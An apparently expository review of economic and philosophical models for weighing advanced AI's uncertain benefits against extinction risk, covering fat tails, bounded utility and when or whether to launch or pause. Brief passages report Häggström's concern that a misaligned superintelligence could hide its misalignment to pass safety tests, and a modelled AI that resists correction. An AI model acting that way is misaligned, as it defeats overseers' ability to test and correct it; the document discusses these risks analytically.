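Suppose a programme costs five times its median benefit. The mean benefit is 20 times the median, so on average the programme returns four times its cost. But it has only about a 26 percent chance of recovering its cost.

The top 1 percent of outcomes account for 55 percent of the mean, and the top 5 percent account for 79 percent. If a government ignored that top 5 percent, the mean would fall to about four times the median and the programme would no longer look worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on outcomes with a one-in-20 chance of happening, which are the ones forecasters know least about.

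The mean is a good guide for someone who makes many similar bets, because the wins offset the losses, but humanity will probably introduce advanced AI only once. With a distribution this lopsided, it would take about 1,700 independent bets to bring the typical error of the average down to half the mean.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies how the gap between average and typical results affects choices over long periods. In one example, a stock gains 10 percent in a good year and loses 80 percent in a bad one, and 5 percent of years are bad. Its expected growth is 5.5 percent a year, but an investor with the usual share of bad years gets only about 1 percent a year. After a century, average wealth across investors has multiplied by 211, while the typical investor's has multiplied by 2.7.

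Eden and colleagues prove that risk aversion (γ) determines which outcomes matter most to a decision. Over a long enough period, people should choose as if they expected an unusually lucky run if their γ is below 1, an unusually unlucky run if it is above 1, and a typical run only if it is exactly 1. The lucky runs are so rare that people who plan for them will almost certainly be disappointed.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

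In a distribution with a fat tail, extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two distributions for how much the planet would eventually warm if greenhouse gases doubled. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is less than one in a million under a bell curve and 1.4 percent, about 20,000 times as high, under a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Observations near the middle of the range give little evidence about which distribution is right.

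The economist Martin Weitzman had already shown how such tails arise. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) proves what he calls the dismal theorem. A simple version of the argument follows.

1. The logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is.
2. People estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which include few or no disasters.
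3. Averaging over all the widths that remain possible produces a distribution with fatter tails than any single bell curve.
4. For larger and larger disasters, the probability falls only as a power of the disaster's size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises exponentially.
5. The amount people should give up today for one more unit of future consumption therefore grows without limit, unless something limits how bad the disaster can be.

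The log-normal example shows the third step on a small scale. The mean is about 20 times the median if the uncertainty in each factor is known to be 3, but about 63 times the median if that uncertainty is equally likely to be 2 or 4.

To avoid an infinite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption based on what people would pay to prevent the end of civilisation. Suppose γ is 2 and civilisation has a 0.5 percent chance of ending. If each person values preventing this at 1,000 times their annual consumption, they should give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. If they value it at 100 times, they should give up 33 percent, and nobody has measured which valuation is right.

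In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's theorem holds only if the tails are extremely fat or risk aversion is very high. He also finds its implications absurd. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth is one in 10^20. The distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't seem to have a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. Weitzman agrees that a limit on the loss removes the infinity, but answers that the result then depends on an arbitrary limit. His reply holds even if Nordhaus is right about the climate, because past collapses are weak evidence about dangers that have never occurred.

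### Whether benefits have a mirror image

Economists encountered the same problem with gains about three centuries ago. In the St. Petersburg game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a coin until it lands tails and wins $2^n, where n is the number of flips. The chance of exactly n flips is 1/2^n, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected prize, and the total is infinite. Few people would pay even $100 to play. *From the St. Petersburg paradox to the dismal theorem* (2020) draws the parallel with Weitzman's result.

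If the bank can pay no more than 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected prize falls to only $41.

If the width of the curve in Weitzman's model is unknown, the upper tail of future consumption is fat as well. Whether this tail makes expected utility infinite, as the lower tail does in the dismal theorem, depends on γ. When γ is below 1, it does, because the utility of consumption (its value to the person) has no ceiling and rises exponentially with the logarithm of consumption. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even the fattest upper tail can add only a limited amount. People with γ around 2, a common estimate, should therefore give rare disasters far more weight in their decisions than rare windfalls.

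### The ceiling on the value of wealth

At γ = 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c. Counting present consumption as 1,

- doubling it raises utility from −1 to −1/2, a gain of 1/2;
- making it infinite raises utility from −1 to 0, a gain of 1.

For any γ above 1, multiplying a person's consumption by k gives them a fraction 1 − k^(1 − γ) of the maximum utility they could gain from consuming more. When γ is 2, doubling consumption gives half of that maximum, so infinite consumption is worth exactly twice as much as a doubling.

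| γ | Doubling | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 75% | 99% | 99.99% |

At 30 percent growth a year, consumption would rise tenfold in about nine years. By then, someone with a γ of 2 would have 90 percent of the possible gain in utility, so it would hardly matter whether growth later stopped or became explosive. Jones makes the same point about a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite. In Growiec and Prettner's model, greater wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction only if utility has no ceiling.

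The upper limit depends on extending a formula far beyond the evidence for it. Economists estimate γ from ordinary choices about savings, insurance and work, but nobody has had to choose between being ten times and a thousand times as rich. Eden and colleagues report that the economist Antony Millner considers this type of formula the weakest point of Weitzman's argument. The formula also treats greater wealth as having more of a single good, whereas advanced AI might create goods that no one can buy today.

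### Why extra years and extra people escape it

Longer life is one such good. With γ at 2, raising a person's consumption from its current level to infinity for one year is worth a year of their current consumption, valued at what an extra dollar is worth to them now. For an American consuming $85,000 a year, that is $85,000. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, makes a year of life worth $250,000. An extra year of life at an ordinary standard of living is thus worth about three times as much as raising consumption to infinity for a year.

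With Bostrom's γ of 0.26 for life-years, the value of a life grows in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, so each further year adds value and the total has no upper limit. Discounting would set a limit, but anyone who relies on it has to justify why a person's own later years should count for less.

Extra people add even more value. On the impersonal view, each additional good life is worth as much as the first, so total value rises in proportion to the number of people, and the only limit is how many the universe can support.

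### Counting possible future lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that number for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it contains about 10^13 stars. Future engineers could surround each star with computers that perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. The number of minds they could run at once is therefore

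10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 for every second. Bostrom's more conservative estimate assumes no simulated minds and 10 billion biological people around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would still lose more than 10^13 lives.

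The two figures for the number of people alive at once differ by a factor of 10^15. Most of that gap depends on whether a simulated mind would be conscious, and we can't determine that by measuring computing power.

These numbers seem to favour building advanced technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concludes that safety should come first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth

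0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years of delay.

The number of people cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. The ranking therefore holds whether the future contains 10^23 people or a few billion. But it depends on how long the future lasts and on giving distant lives full weight. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years, so a percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about one year of delay.

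On the person-affecting view, Bostrom notes, speed matters as well as safety, because people alive now have to survive long enough to benefit.

### Objections to the totals

Many people reject the premise that it would be an enormous loss if future generations never came to exist. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments acting on this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that a democracy can't base its policy on totals that count future generations, because voters would not accept those sacrifices. Their objection is to using the argument in politics, and the argument could still be sound as ethics.

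In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the method for the sake of argument but disputes the numbers. An existential risk is a threat of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. His blog post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* quotes an earlier estimate that the future could hold at least 10^16 lives even if people never leave Earth. By that estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

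Thorstad first objects that such estimates treat the risk over the whole future as something people can reduce now. A population of one billion people who each live a century would take a billion years to produce 10^16 lives. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to average less than about two in a million per century. People today can lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less control over the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

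He also objects that the estimates ignore background risk, the danger that remains after people have dealt with the present one. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. Humanity can then expect to last another (1 − r)/r centuries. If people removed this century's risk entirely, the figure would rise to 1/r. The difference is

1/r − (1 − r)/r = 1 century,

whatever the value of r. With a risk of 1 percent per century, removing a full percentage point is therefore worth about 100 years of delay, compared with 10 million in Bostrom's calculation.

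Defenders of the large totals reply that the risk may not stay constant. If humanity survives the next century or two, it might become far safer, perhaps because it has spread to other planets or because advanced AI helps to prevent disasters. Even a small chance of this greatly increases the estimate. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk falls permanently to one in a million per century, and otherwise it stays at 1 percent, the expected future is about a million years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 10,000 years. The mathematics is correct, but nearly all the value comes from a scenario with a 1 percent probability, and nobody has shown that 1 percent is a better guess than one in a million.

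Thorstad's other objection is that large totals assume people will fill all the room available, although birth rates have fallen in most countries as they have grown richer. *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, describes how this objection affects a model of space settlement by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If settlers move on only when a planet becomes crowded, after about 1,000 years, the model favours spending on existential risk only while the chance of extinction stays below about 0.145 percent per century, almost ten times lower than the threshold with faster settlement. Simulated minds might multiply much faster, since engineers could copy them, but this again raises the question of whether such minds count.

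### Tiny chances of enormous value

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows what can go wrong with such reasoning. A stranger asks a passer-by for $10 and promises to use magic to give a trillion people happy lives. The passer-by puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion and refuses, since the expected benefit is only a thousandth of a life. The stranger then raises the promise to a quintillion people, which raises the expected benefit to 1,000 lives. Nothing limits the size of the promise, so the stranger can always name a number large enough to justify handing over the money.

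Arguments that multiply 10^16 lives by a millionth of a percentage point have the same structure. The objection is much weaker against general concern about AI, since the median AI researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent. It also doesn't apply to estimates of benefits that are merely large and reasonably likely, such as curing several major diseases.

The optimizer's curse is a more ordinary problem. When people compare many uncertain estimates and choose the highest, they tend to choose one that is too high. If ten projects are equally valuable and each estimate has the 57-fold uncertainty of the earlier example, the best-looking project will typically seem about 40 times as valuable as it is. Anyone who looks for the most important cause in the world by comparing rough estimates should expect this error.

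One response is to put a ceiling on utility, for lives as well as for wealth. The mugger's promises then stop being persuasive once they approach the ceiling. But if there are already enough happy people, a person with such preferences would see almost no value in creating or saving another billion. A ceiling also doesn't always remove the influence of rare events. Eden and colleagues find that over long periods, even people whose utility has upper and lower limits can base their choices on extremely unlikely runs of luck.

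A sceptical prior deals with the estimate itself. Before looking at a calculation, a person decides how large such benefits usually are, then combines the two and gives less weight to the less precise. Suppose someone expects a technology to be about as valuable as past ones, give or take a factor of 3, and then sees a calculation with 57-fold uncertainty that makes it 1,000 times as valuable. On a logarithmic scale, the calculation deserves one-sixth of the weight, and the new best guess is

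1,000^(1/6) ≈ 3 times.

A calculation that came out at a million would raise the guess only to 10 times, so making an extreme claim more extreme adds little to the guess. This adjustment also corrects for the optimizer's curse. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a version of it for Pascal's mugging, in which the chance that one person can affect N others falls roughly in proportion to N.

A sceptical prior can lead people to reject true claims. Someone in 1700 who assumed that incomes would keep changing as slowly as they always had would have dismissed a forecast of a more than tenfold rise, which has since happened in many countries. A prior with fatter tails would give more weight to forecasts of large changes, including false ones.

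Others would ignore very small probabilities. Three centuries ago, Bernoulli looked for a level of "moral impossibility" below which a chance is too small to matter. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) describes an experiment that varied the length of the St. Petersburg game and supported Bernoulli's conjecture that people neglect such chances. It is less clear whether they should. Suppose 1,000 cities could each cut the risk of a catastrophe by one in 100,000, but each ignores any chance below one in 10,000. None would act, although together they could cut the risk by one percentage point.

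Of these responses, a sceptical prior seems the most useful for estimates of AI's benefits, because its influence weakens as evidence improves, while a fixed ceiling or cut-off stays the same. For example, if several drugs designed with AI had very large effects in phase III trials, the calculation would become more precise and deserve more weight.

### Why the lower end is open too

The benefits could also be very small, even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Most people could even end up worse off if a few owners capture the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an economy that AI may make much larger while leaving a household with such a small share that the household consumes less than before. In this model, a household that is risk-averse enough would veto the technology even though a good outcome is more likely.

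A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose output rises tenfold, with a 60 percent chance that a household's consumption rises tenfold too and a 40 percent chance that it falls by half. At γ = 2, the expected change in utility is

0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.14,

so the household should accept. At γ = 3 the loss weighs more heavily, the total becomes −0.30, and the household should refuse. It would always gain if it could be sure of keeping its share of the economy, which makes the result depend on taxes and ownership as much as on technology.

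Harms can cancel benefits as well. An AI that helps biologists design medicines could also help someone design a pathogen, and a large pandemic could take away more years of life than several cures add.

More output might also do little to improve people's lives. Ruan points out that land, human attention and social status could stay scarce after AI makes intelligence abundant. If people mostly want a better position than their neighbours, they can't all get it, however rich they become. AI can also change people's wants as it satisfies them, so heavy use of a product is weak evidence that it benefits users. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to share some of this doubt, since it expects even rapid AI progress to do little for life satisfaction.

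## Whether and when to build it, given the upside

Nobody can put firm limits on the benefits of advanced AI, but governments and companies still have to decide whether and when to build it. Economists and philosophers have calculated how large a chance of AI killing everyone would be worth accepting for those benefits, and their answers range from about 0.001 percent to 97 percent. Much of the gap comes from whether they count income or years of life, and whether they compare building AI now with building it later or never building it.

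### Trading income against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a society that chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year makes people permanently 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration.

An American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. One more year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6 percent, so it is worth having. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with a year's consumption. Society should stop when the ratio reaches

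10% / 1% = 10.

How soon the ratio reaches the limit depends on risk aversion (γ). When γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total risk of 33 percent. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit falls to 5, below today's ratio of 6, and they should not run the AI at all.

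In Jones's second model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI. If they survive, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, or income becomes infinite at once. The AI may also halve the death rate. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
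| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite income justifies only a small risk. At these values, halving the death rate makes far more difference than any amount of money.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". Extra income adds less and less to a year a person would have lived anyway, while a lower death rate adds whole years.

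The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. The death rate in the model starts at 1 percent a year, and Jones discounts the future at another 1 percent after allowing for births. Each later year therefore counts for 2 percent less than the one before, and the whole future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 = 66.7 years. The largest risk worth taking for that gain is

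1 − 50/66.7 = 25 percent,

whatever the value of γ. At a γ of 2 or 3, income adds only a few percentage points to this figure in the table. At a γ close to 1, it adds 32 points with fast growth and 70 with infinite income.

However, Jones assumes that the death rate doesn't rise with age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In real populations, halving death rates at every age adds only about eight years. At a 1 percent discount rate, eight extra years are worth about 16 percent as much as the 40 years that someone already has left, which would justify a risk of about 14 percent. A risk of 25 percent makes sense only if AI also slows ageing.

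Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would prevent an endless series of generations from living. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and when the future is barely discounted, this extra growth outweighs almost everything else. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

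All these figures treat a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should accept less risk.

### A much stricter result

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion. They compare growth of 1.75 percent a year with a world in which AI takes over and either produces rapid growth or kills everyone immediately. If AI produces growth of 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the acceptable risk of extinction is 45 percent when γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent when γ is 2.

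The last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 percent for the same γ, even though growth is faster, mainly because the two models differ in how much people already have to lose. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive. Their three results imply that they put present consumption at about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 2, people that rich already have all but 1/47,000 of the utility that consumption can give them, so they have almost nothing to gain from AI.

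The same assumption implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an American. People accept ordinary dangers for far less. Jones bases his ratio of 6 on what they accept, so his figure is the better guide when γ is 2. But in both models, higher income alone justifies little risk if γ is well above 1. Growiec and Prettner count only consumption, so their result doesn't apply to an AI that extends life.

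They also consider an AI whose goals suit people at first but later lead to extinction, because circumstances change and the AI resists correction. With a γ of 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, accepting certain extinction would be worthwhile if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at a discount rate of 3 percent everything after that date accounts for only 0.28 percent of the value of the future. Someone who cares as much about people born in 200 years as about people alive today would refuse.

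### Now or never

Bostrom counts years of life for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a person who doesn't play is safe.

Let m0 be the yearly hazard of death before the launch and m1 the hazard after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. Launching now gives people a better expected life than never launching if

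p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If quality stays the same and average remaining life rises from 40 years to 1,400, the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent. If remaining life rises only to 60 years, the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/60 = 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, the second figure would rise to 67 percent.

The 97 percent limit is sensitive to how future years are valued. Bostrom's own risk aversion for years of life makes the long life worth only 14 times the ordinary one, which lowers the limit to 93 percent. His 3 percent discount rate has a much larger effect, lowering the limit to 44 percent, because it makes the long life worth about 33 undiscounted years and the ordinary one about 18. All three limits also assume that people who don't launch now never will.

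### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk while people wait, but some of them die before the launch. Suppose p starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate k of 0.1, or about 10 percent a year. The formula in Bostrom implies that the best time to launch is when p has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (k + m0).

With a 1,400-year life to gain, this is 19 percent, which takes about nine and a half years.

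The best launch date is earlier when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If k is 1, the risk falls to about 2 percent in three years, and further delay brings little benefit. If k is 0.01, the formula gives 69 percent, which is above the starting risk, so waiting would do more harm than good. Across the cases Bostrom examines, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If the risk is extreme and research does not lower it, the best choice is never to launch.

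A longer life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. The table uses the same starting risk of 50 percent and the same k of 0.1.

| Average remaining life after success | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 20 years | 7% |
| 100 years | 14 years | 12% |
| 200 years | 11 years | 16% |
| 1,400 years | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 10,000 years | 9.2 years | 20% |
| No limit | 9.2 years | 20% |

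People who disagree about whether AI could extend life to 200 years or 10,000 disagree by only about two years on when to launch it.

### Why the size of the upside drops out

If the upside V is very large, the years people live while they wait hardly matter in comparison. What matters is the chance of receiving V. After a wait of t years, a fraction e^(−m0·t) of people are still alive, and the launch succeeds with probability 1 − p(t). The best date is the one that maximises

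(1 − p(t)) × e^(−m0·t) × V.

V multiplies the result for every launch date equally, so it can't affect which date is best. A trillion-fold larger upside raises the value of a successful launch, but it raises the loss from dying before it by the same factor.

Near the best date, waiting another year raises the chance of success by about k × p. It also loses about m0 × (1 − p), because people who would have benefited die first. The two are equal when

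k × p = m0 × (1 − p), or p = m0 / (k + m0).

If m0 is 0.025 and k is 0.1, p is 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent. Falling from 50 to 20 percent takes ln(0.5/0.2)/0.1, or about nine years.

On the impersonal view, later generations can still enjoy the future if individuals die, so only the end of humanity forfeits it. Suppose the chance that something other than AI ends humanity is 0.1 percent a year, so that m0 is 0.001. People should then wait until p is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years. The wait is four times as long solely because the hazard is smaller, even though the upside is vastly larger on this view.

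Bostrom credits Binder with an earlier, simpler model from 2021 of the same choice between the danger of waiting and the danger of launching. It also explains why rivals might launch too soon. A government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk from launching fell to 9 percent. Publishing a safety technique that cut this risk from 15 to 8 percent could lead that government to launch at once, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

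V still helps determine whether launching is better than never launching, and how much people should spend to increase k.

### Impatience and quality of life

Bostrom finds that discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. The table shows the best wait for the same example with a 1,400-year life after success.

| Quality of life after success | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
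| Twice as good | 9.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 times as good | 9.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 9.2 years | 3.4 years |

An impatient person has less reason to risk the next few decades for AI that only lengthens life, because most of that benefit comes far in the future, but their impatience is a reason to hurry if AI makes life much better straight away.

Improving life after the launch has a limited effect on the best launch date, for the same reason that lengthening it does. Once that life is good enough, the years before the launch hardly count, and further improvement multiplies the value of every launch date by about the same factor. Making it 1,000 times as good instead of 10 times as good brings the best date forward by only seven months.

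### The deaths that delay would cause

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay means about 62 million more deaths. This is why Bostrom responds to the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by pointing out that we will all die without it too.

With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths. For people alive now, a year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk, p, by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point, which would offset the deaths during that year. The required reduction is smaller when p is high, because many of the people who die while waiting would otherwise have died in the catastrophe.

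Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a delay. Its death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. He uses that rate because he assumes a constant death rate and an average remaining life of 40 years. In reality, most people now alive face a low death rate that rises as they age, and the average over the next two decades will be about 1 percent a year. With the death rate m0 set to 0.01, the best time to launch in the earlier example is after 17 years, when the risk p has fallen to 9 percent. The wait is nearly twice as long as with Bostrom's rate, and the risk at launch is half as high.

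Counting deaths also overstates the harm from delay if AI cures diseases without slowing ageing, because many of the people who died would have lived only a few more years with a cure.

### When a pause would help most

In practice, safety research won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but before its developers release it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70 percent a year at first, then by 25 percent, 5 percent and finally 2 percent, as the easier problems run out.

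By the earlier formula, waiting is worthwhile at the first of these rates until the risk falls to about 2 percent, but at the last rate only while the risk exceeds 54 percent. The best pause therefore usually comes after AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would even speed up AGI development so that the period of fast safety progress starts sooner.

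This advice depends on the burst of progress, for which there is no direct evidence because nobody has yet paused at that stage. It also requires developers to stop when competition is likely to be fiercest. Bostrom notes that the leading company could use up its lead on safety work, but that any lead is now only a few months.

Safety tests could help determine how long the pause should last. In another of Bostrom's models, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. The chance that a system fails any given test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80 percent fails 80 percent of the time. Passing one test lowers the estimated risk to about 20 percent, and passing three lowers it to about 9 percent, even before counting any improvement in the system. The best plan is then a rule for adjusting the length of the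 pause in response to test results, instead of a fixed end date.

The calculation assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, the estimate would stay at 50 percent no matter how many tests a system passed.

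A medical breakthrough could justify a longer pause. If existing AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, people could wait for safer AI without dying first. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90 percent within five years, so waiting 50 years would expose people to less than ten years' worth of today's risk of death. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because trials and delivery take a long time. Such AI could raise death rates sooner by making biological weapons easier to produce.

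Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom worries that a government might exempt its armed forces, or that development might move to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a ban, so AI might advance abruptly when it ended. A temporary pause might become permanent. He adds that a failed campaign for a pause could still bring more money for safety research. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

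### Other routes to the same cures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, deny that the only choice is between building AI now and never getting its benefits. They expect superintelligence to be wonderful if people take the time to build it properly, but think rushing would almost certainly kill everyone, including the sick people it was meant to save. Medical research can continue in the meantime, with help from AI systems that do only particular tasks. People who are dying now could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

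Narrow AI would lengthen the best wait in Bostrom's model too. If it halved the hazard of death from 2.5 to 1.25 percent a year, the best wait in the earlier example would rise from 9 to 15 years. But that would require large medical gains within a few years, and AI has not yet produced them. Brain preservation is even more speculative, since nobody has revived a person from a preserved brain. In a reply to critics on an online forum, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine or preservation would justify waiting longer, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

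Much of this dispute is about the values of p and k. In Bostrom's model, waiting is also better when the initial risk is very high. If p starts at 99 percent and falls at 2 percent a year, the best wait is about 30 years. Under the model, people should then launch even though the risk is still 54 percent, because waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved. Yudkowsky and Soares probably wouldn't accept that, so better estimates of the risk wouldn't settle the whole disagreement.

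### Future generations

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped found the view that the far future matters enormously. Häggström accepts that Bostrom states this limit openly, but thinks policymakers may treat the results as advice anyway. Some critics on the forum compared the approach to being willing to kill everyone else for a chance at personal survival.

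Bostrom replied there that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a better view, though not the whole truth, and that working out what it implies is therefore useful. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in distant millennia. The critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Governments plan for climate change over decades and for nuclear waste over centuries.

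One critic asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a very large upside, the wait would grow from 9 years to 19, and the risk at launch would fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent. Expected benefits change slowly around the best date, so waiting longer can make humanity much safer while only slightly reducing people's own expected benefits. Bostrom's short delays therefore hold only if people care almost nothing about what happens after they die.

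Many people also care about particular people other than themselves. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have longer to live. Bostrom replies in his paper that the grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake, and that the two effects could roughly cancel. His reply covers affection between living relatives, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

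### Who would gain and who would decide

The best launch date differs from person to person. By the rule for a very large upside, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch at a 50 percent risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 14 percent, which takes about 12 years in the example. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many old and sick people, favours an earlier launch. Jones notes that poor people would also be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

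Some people think a life of about 70 years is complete and that further years add little. On that view, the young have more to lose from an early launch, and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

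The models assume that everyone who survives gets the benefits. Forum critics doubted this, since the owners of AI might keep its treatments for themselves or use it to dominate everyone else. One critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The go/no-go rule would then count it as an improvement to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400), against 40 now. Few people would call that a good bargain, so an average can't be the only test. The models also leave out futures that would be worse than death.

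Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Nobody has asked humanity for its consent, as a surgeon would ask a patient before a dangerous operation. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying by 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, and a very old or sick person might well answer differently. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint on behalf of the dying, saying that nobody has asked them whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

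Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision. These people's careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk, and competition may push them to take more. Their γ could then be much lower than the public's, and in the same models, very large risks are worth taking at a γ of 1 or below.

### Limiting the pace

Governments could limit how fast companies scale up AI without choosing a launch date in advance. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by using more of it and by letting time pass. It can learn quickly by expanding use, at the risk of irreversible harm, or wait more safely and delay the benefits. Earlier models allowed for only one of these ways of learning.

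The company may know more than the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a policy in which the regulator limits how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusts that limit as evidence arrives.

- If the company wants to go faster than is good for society, the limit stops it.
- If the company chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something bad enough to worry even a firm that is too fond of risk. Society then benefits from its caution as well.

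They prove that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this policy is also the only one with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. The result still holds if safety research gradually makes the technology less dangerous.

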